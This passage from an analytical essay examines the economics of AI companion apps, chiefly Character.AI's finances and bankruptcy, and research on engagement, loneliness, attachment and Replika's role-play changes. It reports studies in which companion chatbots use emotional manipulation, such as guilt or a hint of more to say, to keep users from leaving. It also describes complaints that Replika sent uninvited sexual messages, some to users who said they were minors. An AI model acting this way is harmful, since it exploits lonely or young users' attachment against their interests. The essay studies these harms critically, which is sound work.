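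Accounts of how many people subscribe to Character.AI also conflict. The Chinese technology site DoNews (2026) gives a figure of about 139,000, less than 0.7% of the app's users. That number looks out of date. At $9.99 a month, 139,000 subscribers would bring in $16.7 million a year, and OMR's *Millions in revenue with chatbots* gives the same amount as the company's expected revenue for 2024. By August 2026 subscriptions were bringing in $2.8 million a month, the equivalent of about 280,000 people paying full price, or 2.3% of the app's 12 million monthly users. The share has more than tripled, partly because the company had fewer users in 2026.

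### Character.AI's accounts

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, which lets it keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Koebler reported the figures in Colin Adams's sworn declaration, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises them. According to Business Today, Reuters published the same totals for computing and revenue.

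The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Its expected subscription income for all of 2024 would have paid for about five weeks of that year's computing. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, and $19.7 million on salaries and benefits, which brought the total to about $9.5 million a month. Its monthly revenue reached a high of $5.3 million in August 2026, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising.

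Even in its best month, the company fell $4.2 million short of its average bill for computing and salaries. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so it must have had another $4 million or so in monthly costs, presumably including lawyers and possibly marketing and app-store commission. Even if all of that went on lawyers, the company would still have lost about $4 million a month without any lawsuits. This supports its statement that the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

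With 12 million users, the 44 cents that each one brought in and the 58 cents of computing fit the earlier formula, S + h(r − c), as follows:

- subscription income (S) of 23 cents;
- advertising income (hr) of 21 cents;
- computing cost (hc) of 58 cents.

Across all users, the gap of 14 cents comes to about $1.7 million a month, before the company had paid a single employee.

Comparing the 58 cents with the best month's revenue is slightly unfair to the company, because the 58 cents is an average of costs over eight months. Rijo puts computing at 45% of total costs. If that share applied in August, when revenue and losses imply total costs of $13.3 million to $14.3 million, computing cost $6 million to $6.4 million that month, or 50 to 54 cents per user. That is still more than the 44 cents of revenue per user.

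Advertising paid for only about 40% of the computing, so on average an extra hour of free chat lost Character.AI money, although critics often assume that companion companies profit from every additional minute. The company therefore had a financial reason to cut free conversations short, and its tighter limits on free use in 2026 are consistent with that. Long conversations could still be profitable if they persuaded people to subscribe, and the incentive would have reversed if advertising income per hour had grown about two and a half times.

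Investors had seen long conversations as a strength. When the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the company in 2023, its *Investing in Character.AI* (2023) praised users who spent "a whopping two hours per day" on the app. Finance.ua gives the same average for 2026, while Sacra puts it at 75 minutes. The computing cost would be about one cent an hour at two hours a day, and about one and a half cents at 75 minutes. The company earned between 0.7 and 1.2 cents an hour from all sources, which is less than the computing cost under either average and less than half of Ark Invest's estimate of three cents for companion apps in general. If the averages count only the days on which people open the app, the true hours are fewer, and both the cost and the income per hour are higher.

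### What the cost cuts achieved

Character.AI halved its monthly computing bill between 2024 and 2026. According to Adams, it did so by renting cheaper chips and switching to open-weight models. It also cut staff. The lower bill appears to support the reply that cheaper computing will rescue companion companies.

But its app also lost users, going from 20 million a month in February 2025, according to PYMNTS, to about 12 million in the autumn of 2026. On those numbers, computing cost about 50 cents per user a month in 2025 and 58 cents in 2026, so the cost per user seems to have risen even though the price of each token halved in January 2026. People who stayed may have talked more than those who left, and the company's new video features may have offset some of the savings. The comparison is rough, since the 2025 user count comes from a single month, but it suggests that the bill fell at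 least as much because the app lost users as because computing got cheaper.

The company was more successful at increasing its revenue. Sacra estimates that revenue was about $2.5 million a month in July 2025 and more than twice that 13 months later. Advertising revenue grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in that time, while subscription revenue grew only from about $2 million to $2.8 million. Revenue per user rose from around 12 cents to 44 cents.

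To cover all its losses, the company would have needed to earn $10.5 million to $11.5 million a month from advertising, four to five times as much as it did. If advertising revenue had kept growing as fast as it had over the previous 13 months, it would have reached that level in about a year. But growth that starts from almost nothing rarely continues at the same rate, and users had complained about the advertisements, among other changes. The company would also have needed about 90 cents a month in advertising revenue from each user, up from 21 cents. Still, these figures are more encouraging than Koebler's headline, which is that the economics of AI don't work.

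Character.AI had also hoped to raise much more money from investors, and its executives discussed raising "a few hundred million dollars" in August 2025, according to PYMNTS. At its 2026 rate of losses, $300 million would have lasted almost three years. Koebler argues that other AI companies have similar costs, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta differ mainly because they can raise more cash or pay for AI with advertising income. If so, Character.AI failed when it did because its investors' money ran out. Many employees had already left because they had begun "questioning Character's long-term viability".

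### The sale

Character.AI signed a services agreement with Disney on 18 September 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 October its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, became Disney's chief technology officer, and Adams replaced him. The company filed for bankruptcy ten days later.

Disney offered $20 million for a licence, which made it the "stalking horse", the bidder whose initial offer sets the minimum price at an auction. On 4 November the court approved the auction rules, under which a buyer would take the assets free of the company's existing debts and claims as far as the law allows.

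Disney won its licence at the original price, according to results announced on 2 December. CNA reports that non-cash benefits raise the value of Smirks and Pangs' bid for the app from $24.7 million to $32 million. The hearing on both sales was due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month. But state attorneys general opposed the sale of users' data.

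The two winning bids bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than five months of the company's revenue at its August rate. In 2025, the company was valued at $1 billion, 33 times its yearly revenue. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that it listed debts of between $50 million and $100 million. Its lenders and other creditors will therefore probably not recover everything, and shareholders can expect little or nothing. Many shareholders are employees, who took over ownership of the company after its founders returned to Google.

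The 66 employees Disney offered jobs to can expect to do much better. Business Today reports that Disney plans to spend $180 million on them over three years, including retention payments. That is nine times what it will pay for the licence. Their yearly pay alone is about twice what Character.AI was spending on its whole staff. Talented engineers may find a companion company less rewarding to work for than a large entertainment company.

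Whether the new owner can make money depends on what it changes. DoNews reports that the staff had shrunk from more than 80 to just over 20. If salaries fall in proportion, to about $0.6 million a month, and August's revenue and computing costs stay the same, the app will lose between $1.3 million and $1.7 million a month before other expenses, much less than it lost before. To break even before those expenses, it would have to cut computing costs by about another quarter. The company had recently made bigger cuts than that, but with engineers who have now left.

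Limiting free chats would help less than the savings on computing suggest, because advertising revenue would fall too. If the new owner cut total computing costs by a third this way, from $6.2 million to $4.1 million a month, and advertising revenue also fell by a third, from $2.5 million to $1.7 million, total revenue would be $4.5 million, assuming nobody cancelled a subscription. That would leave only $0.4 million a month for salaries and everything else. Charging subscribers more, or persuading more free users to pay, would improve the company's finances much faster.

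### Apps that earn more from each user

Other companies already charge more. The table compares what four of them earn per user. The figures are from different dates, and the revenue figures for Chai and Wrtn are the companies' own claims.

| Company | Revenue per month | Monthly users | Revenue per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | $5.3 million | 12 million | $0.44 |
| Chai | $4 million | 6 to 10 million | $0.40 to $0.67 |
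| Replika | $2 million to $2.5 million | 2 million | $1.00 to $1.25 |
| Wrtn | over $8 million | under 500,000 | about $17 |

Replika sells only subscriptions, and Sacra estimates its revenue at $24 million to $30 million a year. If its users cost as much to serve as Character.AI's, at 58 cents each a month, they bring in about twice their computing costs. That would leave $0.8 million to $1.3 million a month for staff and other expenses, which could be enough for a small company to make a profit but not a large one. Sacra adds that relying on subscriptions limits how many people Replika can attract, which slows its growth but also saves it the expense of serving millions of free users.

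Chai earns little more per user than Character.AI, so it needs much lower costs to make a profit. It runs its own small models and has few employees. CHAI (2025) announced in March that it had passed $30 million in yearly revenue with 12 employees, all engineers. By November, it was claiming $48 million a year. If each employee cost as much as one at Character.AI, about $370,000 a year based on a staff of 80, they would take about 15% of the $30 million. Salaries took 46% of Character.AI's revenue even in August 2026. Chai was also getting money and computing from the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. If they supply computing below its normal price, Chai's costs are lower than a competitor's would be, and its success is weaker evidence that the business can pay for itself.

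Wrtn, a company based in Seoul, takes in more than $8 million a month from fewer than 500,000 users of its two storytelling apps, Crack in South Korea and Kyarapu in Japan, according to Juro Osawa of the news site The Information. That is about one and a half times Character.AI's best month, from a twenty-fourth as many users. Even if serving a Wrtn user cost ten times as much as serving a Character.AI user, the company would have more than $11 a month per user left over. It may spend much of that on advertising to find such customers, and revenue alone doesn't show whether it makes a profit. But with this much revenue per user, conversation with AI characters can probably cover its computing costs.

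Wrtn's customers are devoted fans of anime and games, and they may be paying more for stories than for company. The same could be true of many Character.AI users, and Character.AI described itself in court as an "entertainment platform". Someone who pays $17 a month to take part in a fantasy adventure with a dozen characters isn't necessarily looking for a partner and has little use for a humanlike body. Revenue from romantic apps such as Zeta is better evidence of demand for lifelike partners, although Zeta's users may also enjoy romance as fiction. Researchers could distinguish the two motives by comparing how many paying users keep one character for months with how many switch to new ones every week.

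Wrtn also plans to launch a similar app called OOC in the United States soon, which will test whether its income depends on its market. If American users pay close to $17, other companies will copy the model. If they don't, Wrtn's success may reflect an unusual audience in two countries.

The comparison suggests that a companion business can survive by serving either a small number of people who pay well or a large number at extremely low cost. Character.AI did neither. It had an audience the size of a social network's, the costs of a company that develops AI, and an advertising business barely a year old. A company with a small number of high-paying users depends heavily on the most committed ones, so it has more to lose from any design change that encourages them to spend less time with a character.

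### Companions as one feature of a larger product

Companies that offer companions inside a larger product don't need the companions themselves to make a profit. According to Sacra, Meta has put AI characters into Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, where billions of people already have accounts, so it doesn't have to pay to find users. xAI likewise put its companions, two anime characters and a sarcastic cartoon fox, into Grok.

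A company of Meta's size could afford this. At Character.AI's cost of 58 cents per user per month, serving 100 million people would cost about $700 million a year, and Meta's annual profits are in the tens of billions. The real cost would probably be lower, since most people who come across a character in a messaging app won't talk to it for an hour or more every day.

A large platform may also be better able to profit from long conversations. Ark Invest's projection that advertising could increase companion apps' income fivefold implies about 15 cents per hour of use, roughly ten times Character.AI's computing costs. Meta already has the advertisers and data to reach such rates, whereas Character.AI had to build an advertising business from scratch. If Meta could earn that much, every extra hour would be profitable, and Meta would have a far stronger incentive to hold users' attention than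 Character.AI had.

Time spent with a character may replace time spent scrolling. If an Instagram user talks to a character for half an hour instead of looking at posts and advertisements, Meta loses the income from that half hour and also pays for computing. A companion would pay for itself only if it brought people back more often or kept them from leaving for a competitor. Companies can measure this by offering the characters to only some users, but they have little reason to publish the results.

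Appfigures' figures leave out all of this use because they exclude general assistants and social networks. They therefore miss people who pay for ChatGPT partly because they are attached to it, such as some of those who campaigned for the return of GPT-4o. If only 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025 treated it mainly as a companion, that would be 8 million people, two-thirds of Character.AI's audience in 2026. The 1% is an assumption, but even a share that small could make a general assistant one of the largest companion services in the world without anyone recording it as one.

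## Whether designs that hold users' attention harm them

Millions of people may be attached to chatbots, and whether this harms them depends largely on why they keep coming back. If the chatbot comforts them, the seller and the user want the same thing. If the app makes leaving unpleasant, or talking to it has become a habit that no longer does them any good, the seller earns money at the user's expense.

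Knox and colleagues suggest that a company acting in its commercial interest could harm users by tuning its characters for engagement. The characters could become clingy, and users could lose some of their independence, well-being or human friendships. The researchers don't count a failure to help as harm, so by their definition, one of the largest trials found no harm to well-being, because it found no effect on it.

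### When users say goodbye

An app can try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing it, by searching conversations for 60 parting phrases such as "ttyl" (talk to you later). People said goodbye in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early web chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other collections. They were more likely to do so the more messages they had sent, and in very long conversations more than half of users said goodbye. Any tactic an app uses at that moment therefore reaches its most engaged users most often.

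The researchers then tested how apps respond to a goodbye. They used PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a well-being app whose maker has a legal commitment to a social purpose. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers read the replies and found that, excluding Flourish, 37.4% used at least one emotional tactic to keep the user. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish never used one. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that the character would suffer.

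If people say goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and 37% of those goodbyes get a reply that uses these tactics, then people encounter them in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. This estimate is rough because the researchers used simulated users and new conversations, and a character may respond differently to someone who has talked with it for a year.

It also isn't clear who is responsible for the replies. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertising, which fits the idea that companies try hardest to keep users when they earn money from each extra minute. But Chai carried advertising too, and it had the lowest rate of these replies among the five apps. The researchers don't know whether developers asked for this behaviour or the models picked it up in training. On Character.AI, users write the characters, so some possessive replies may reflect a user's taste for drama.

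To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. People could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative messages, or a neutral farewell, from a fictional app and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using it.

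| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that the character has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

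Every tactic kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The hint worked best, and it made people no more inclined to quit. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, and it raised their curiosity but not their enjoyment. Keeping people longer without adding to their enjoyment is a conflict of interest between the company and its users, though a small one. Grabbing and begging also kept people longer but put them off the app, so a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to remove those tactics but not the hint.

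The hint kept people for an extra 82 seconds after they said goodbye. At Character.AI's 2026 rates, that time would earn less than a thirtieth of a cent, and the computing would cost slightly more than it earned. The hint is profitable only if it brings people back the next day or leads them to subscribe, and the experiments measured neither.

The participants were also strangers to Jessie, and many wrote back only to be polite. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. One told the character that it was "going to stop existing lol". Guilt played no measurable part in these short chats, but it could matter much more to someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

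### Relief from loneliness

Companions also do something users want. In 2022, investors in Replika told De Freitas that one of the app's main features was making people less lonely, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. He and his colleagues tested this claim in a series of experiments, published as *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024).

In one study, people rated their loneliness before and after a 15-minute chat. The researchers compared a caring companion with a general assistant without emotional responses and a limited assistant that could only convert units, do basic arithmetic and help with grammar. All three ran on GPT-4, so the differences between them probably came from their instructions. People felt more heard by the caring chatbot than by the general assistant, and feeling heard explained how much their loneliness fell. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*,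 a summary of a seminar De Freitas gave at the Bangkok business school, reports that companions also did better than other technologies that lonely people commonly use.

Evidence from people who use companions by choice is weaker. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which Replika users reported less loneliness, greater well-being and fewer suicidal thoughts. These findings rely on self-reports, and users the app disappointed may already have stopped using it.

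In the Harvard Gazette podcast transcript *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), De Freitas calls the relief from loneliness temporary. Sellers benefit from this because someone who feels lonely again tomorrow has a reason to return, just as restaurants benefit when customers get hungry again. This conflicts with the user's interests only if comfort today leads to more loneliness later.

On the same podcast, Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives a reason why it might. A chatbot always takes the user's side, whereas a friend will sometimes tell you to get out of bed or that you owe someone an apology. She thinks people grow through such friction. If she is right, the chatbot's constant support comforts people but also deprives them of a chance to grow, and a 15-minute experiment would detect only the comfort.

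### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a longer experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

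OpenAI sells the product being tested, which is a reason for caution. But the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the teams registered their questions and hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. Participants received $100 each, so they may have kept taking part when ordinary users would have lost interest.

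People who used a chatbot by voice seemed at first to be less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, those who talked about non-personal matters were more dependent. Intimacy may therefore not be the main danger, since a person who asks a chatbot for help with every small decision may come to depend on it as much as one who confides in it.

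In a trial where researchers assigned the chatbot's voice and the topic of conversation, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whatever the voice or topic. This doesn't prove that heavier use harmed them, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and people who were already lonely or going through a bad month may have talked more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results also don't show whether they would have been better off without one.

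To test whether heavy use makes people lonelier, researchers could randomly limit some heavy users to half an hour a day and see whether they became less lonely than those without a limit. A company could easily run this experiment, but it may not want to know the answer if its income depends on heavy users.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot tries harder to form a relationship. They used a "steering vector", a pattern they added to an open model's internal calculations while it wrote. At a dose of +1, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences. At 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

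The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, a sample chosen to match the census, to one of five doses. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics.

In the first conversation, people found the friendly versions (doses above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (doses below 0) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people came to find the friendly chatbots less engaging and the cold ones more so. They didn't find the friendly ones any more helpful.

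But people grew more attached to the friendly versions. When the researchers asked each week how sad they felt that the conversations were ending, users of the friendly versions scored 6 points higher than users of the cold ones, and the gap tended to widen. They also scored nearly 6 points higher on wanting to seek company from AI in future. Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, and people can keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

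The friendly versions improved people's mood a little after each chat, but this effect faded over the month. They had no measurable effect on well-being. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social ties into two scores. On emotional health, the friendly and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. The trial therefore rules out a large average benefit or harm over a month of brief chats.

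People who discussed their emotions ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. The politics group had improved and the emotions group hadn't changed, which suggests that discussing emotions did no harm but lacked the benefit of discussing politics. This comparison is weaker because the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one conversation or twenty.

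A company gains when its users want more of its product, and here the users got little in return. The trial is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than the experiments on goodbyes, because it measured what people wanted after a month rather than how long they stayed in a single chat. By Knox and colleagues' standard, it is evidence of harm only if the chats displaced something better. At ten minutes a session, users spent about three and a half hours chatting over the month, which an average Character.AI user would spend in less than three days. So little use could hardly displace sleep, work or friends, and the trial doesn't show what heavy use does.

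Averages can also hide people who do badly. Kirk and colleagues tracked each person's ratings and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign that dependence is forming. They calculated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one (the "number needed to harm"). The number was 11 when they compared people who discussed their emotions with the friendly version to people who discussed politics with the cold one.

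These numbers imply that about 25% of people with a friendly chatbot appeared to want it more and like it less, but so did about 21% of people with a cold one. Ratings vary from week to week, so some people will show this pattern by chance. Friendliness may have caused only the extra four cases in every hundred people. If it had no effect, a difference that large would still turn up about one time in 40.

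Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a friendliness dose of about 0.5 and fell at the maximum, where people seemed to find the chatbot too much. The typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as the chatbot at a dose of 0.28, and models are becoming friendlier every year. Developers commonly train their models on people's ratings of single conversations. A company that does this will choose the friendlier version, even though its advantage in ratings mostly disappears within a month and its users will become more attached. The company could avoid this mistake by asking people again after four weeks, but their attachment would still be worth money to it.

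After a month, users of the friendly versions were also about 5 points more inclined than users of the cold ones to believe that AI really is conscious. A single conversation had no such effect. Suleyman wants companies to stop encouraging this belief.

People who only read such conversations respond less favorably. For *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) generated 2,240 conversations, most of which featured a chatbot that validated the user's feelings, claimed emotions or professed a bond, and asked 4,274 people in four countries to rate them. The raters liked and trusted the chatbot less when it behaved like a companion, and women and older people reacted most strongly. Someone who reads a friend's chat may see flattery where the friend feels understood. Because the friend is the customer, outsiders' disapproval won't restrain a company much unless the outsiders are parents,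 journalists or regulators.

### A year of use, and the people most at risk

Nobody has run an experiment that lasts for years, so the evidence about long relationships with chatbots comes from observing people who chose to use them. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek company from chatbots, which may then have made them lonelier. If both effects are real, a survey taken at a single moment would exaggerate the harm, because some of the loneliest users would have been lonely before they started.

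*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), a study led from Aalto University in Finland, tried to separate whether companions cause distress from whether distressed people turn to them. It compared the language of nearly 2,000 Replika users' Reddit posts in the year before and the year after they first mentioned using a companion, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. It then made the same comparison for similar people who hadn't mentioned one. The Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to Verkkouutiset's *Romanttinen suhde tekoälyyn voi etäännyttää ihmissuhteista*.

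This is better evidence than a survey, but the comparison can't account for what people didn't write about. Someone whose marriage is failing may install Replika in March and be more depressed by December because of the divorce. People who join a forum about companions may also become more willing to write about their loneliness, which software can't distinguish from becoming lonelier. The researchers say their results don't settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is good or bad. The 18 users they interviewed often turned to the app when they were sad or having trouble with other people, and some used it to rehearse difficult conversations, such as one with their boss. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, suspects that tireless support gradually makes real relationships seem like too much effort.

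Researchers at Stanford University studied more than 1,000 users of Character.AI and had access to some users' conversations. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that intense use was associated with lower well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in. People who shared more sensitive information with the characters also tended to have lower well-being, though this may be because unhappy people have more to confide.

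The Stanford results also suggest that surveys underestimate how many people use chatbots for emotional support, perhaps because some people who start using them for entertainment end up talking about their problems. Just under 12% of the users said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but more than 80% of the conversations the researchers analysed involved emotional or social support.

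Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 people who already used companions. They measured psychological impact, which covered the intensity of the relationship and signs of dependence such as distress when use stops. It was most strongly associated with how far users saw the character as able to think and act for itself, how far they felt it was aware of them, and how much they engaged with it. Companies can influence all three through design, but a survey can't show whether changing the design would change users' dependence.

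The most profitable users may also be the most at risk, because the Stanford results suggest that intense use goes with low well-being among people who have nobody else. If many of the best-paying subscribers are such people, the conflict of interest is much worse than the trials suggest, since those mostly recruited ordinary adults and measured averages. If the best-paying subscribers are mostly fans of interactive fiction with plenty of friends, the conflict may hardly exist. Companies know who pays and how long they talk, and could survey them about their well-being, while outside researchers can do little more than ask for volunteers.

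### When a character changes

Attachment also makes users vulnerable to changes the company makes. De Freitas and his colleagues studied users' reactions after Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023, under pressure from Italy's data protection authority, and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. They collected 54,861 posts from the two products' Reddit forums, written in the 30 days before and after each change. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Among posts that expressed the loss of a companion, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

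After Replika's change, negative posts were above their earlier level on 29 of the next 30 days, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). A language model classified the posts, and two of the researchers checked 350 of them by hand.

El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* reports that sadness rose by 2.67 standard deviations for Replika and 1.41 for ChatGPT. Those changes would be extremely large for individual people, so they probably describe daily averages for a whole forum, which vary much less.

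Other researchers have found similar reactions on Reddit. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a forum for people with AI partners, reports that about 17% of the discussions concern model updates and loss. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5, posts about model changes jumped and posts sharing creative work fell.

But people who post on Reddit are more committed than most users, and angry people post more. De Freitas predicts that the average user would react the same way but less strongly, which is plausible but untested. The researchers also measured people's language and didn't diagnose anyone.

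Some of the anger was probably ordinary customer dissatisfaction. Erotic role-play was part of Replika's paid subscription, so subscribers had lost something they were paying for, and some ChatGPT users may have disliked GPT-5 for reasons unrelated to companionship.

De Freitas and his colleagues distinguished grief from a customer's disappointment by asking Replika users to imagine losing their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, car, voice assistant or video-game character. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing the companion as by the other losses, but they expected to mourn it less than a pet and more than any of the products. In a related survey by the same team, 101 Replika users from Reddit reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. These were enthusiasts who volunteered, and people often misjudge how they will feel about a loss.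 Still, their answers make it hard to dismiss the posts as complaints about a product.

The grief doesn't by itself show that a company profits from hurting its users. A company that upsets its most loyal customers also loses money, so both sides would prefer to avoid such changes. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard lists four signs of attachment: wanting to stay close, distress at separation, turning to the other for comfort and feeling secure. De Freitas doesn't think attachment is bad in itself, because it can give people this sense of security. De Freitas argues that a secure bond helps people go out into the world, and that a character that makes its user feel guilty for leaving works against this.

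A study by researchers at the universities of Surrey and Cardiff gives his distinction some support. They analysed 1,131 Reddit posts about Replika and surveyed 610 American adults who had used companion apps. Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"* reports that people felt more vulnerable if they thought the company controlled their companion, or if the companion seemed to need them. People who found their companion warm and caring felt better and less vulnerable. These are correlations, and happier people may describe their companions more kindly. But if the pattern holds, a company could make its companions less needy and keep the warmth that most users came for.

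Removing warmth from a character that people already love is harder. GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor but also less flattering, and critics of companion apps ask for changes like reducing flattery. De Freitas advises companies to avoid updates that alter a chatbot's warmth. A company that finds its character too flattering can therefore hurt existing users by correcting it or future users by leaving it alone.

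The company could offer the corrected version to new users only, but the people most attached to the old one would keep using it, and it may harm them most. It could also prepare people for the change. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that how people cope with losing a companion depends partly on whether they see the loss as final, and that no platform had designed a deliberate ending. OpenAI announced GPT-5 beforehand, whereas Luka removed the role-play without warning. Negative posts rose about half as much after OpenAI's change as after Luka's, but ChatGPT was never mainly a companion, so the notice may have made little difference.

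## What companies did with safeguards under commercial pressure

Luka said it removed erotic role-play from Replika to make the app safer, but it partly restored the feature after customers asked for it back. Character.AI, Meta, xAI and OpenAI have also had to choose publicly between a safeguard and something their users wanted. These choices are a better test of the theory than a hypothetical market shared by two companies.

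Nobody outside a company can be sure why it did something. Its public statements give the reasons it wants to be known for. Internal messages are more candid, but most become public through lawyers or journalists, who choose which ones to quote. Claims in a lawsuit are one side's case until a court has tested them. Even a monopolist may skip a safeguard to save money or time, so it is also hard to tell whether competition was the cause. Better evidence of competition would be signs that a company feared losing users to rivals or was offering what they refused to.

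### Replika and its paying customers

Luka, the company behind Replika, charged $19.99 a month for a subscription that let users make the character their partner or spouse, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the moral standing of AI in relationships with people. The paper reports that the app had more than 25 million users by 2023 and that about half had chosen a romantic partner. That share probably describes active or paying users, since half of 25 million people can't have been subscribers.

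Luka's rules limited its Replika app to adults, but the company did little to keep children out. Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*, a review of the app, questioned how Luka could know users' ages without asking them. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined complaints from users who described uninvited sexual messages. Some reported that the chatbot continued after a user had said they were under age. Others saw the flirting as a sales technique, and one said the chatbot had started by trying to sell them nude pictures with a $110 subscription. The complaints show what could happen but not how often, and only 23 concerned the role-play feature itself.

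On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, under threat of a fine of up to €20 million. De Freitas and colleagues report that Luka responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic role-play worldwide. According to PC Gamer, Luka made no announcement, and users found out when their characters began to change the subject. The Decoder reported that Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, said more powerful models made it difficult to make an unfiltered product "really safe for everyone". The regulator's order and Kuyda's explanation, neither of which involves a rival company, make safety and legal risk the likely reasons for the removal.

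Kuyda also said she never meant Replika to be an "adult toy" and that few people used it as one, according to Business Insider (2023). But users collected Replika advertisements that had promised flirting and role-play, and The Decoder reprinted one they had posted.

One user who lost the feature, a man named Butterworth, considered himself married to his Replika, Lily Rose. He called her "a shell of her former self", according to the Reuters story *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, published in Lincoln Daily News. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Kuyda let anyone who had joined before 1 February switch back to the older version.

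Journalists disagreed about what this meant. Another Reuters article, *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, and Motherboard reported that the feature was back for existing users. Business Insider reported the same, then published a correction because Kuyda had said that Replika would not support erotic content in future. Both accounts can be right if existing users got back a chatbot that still flirted while new users got one that didn't.

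The compromise kept existing subscribers happy and lost Luka only the revenue that later customers would have paid for the feature. It worked less well as a safeguard, because Luka hadn't properly checked ages before February and a teenager could have held one of the older accounts. Luka removed the feature because of a regulator and partly restored it because of paying customers. Competition may have made Luka more anxious about losing those customers, but they still had few other companion apps to move to.

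### Character.AI and its teenage users

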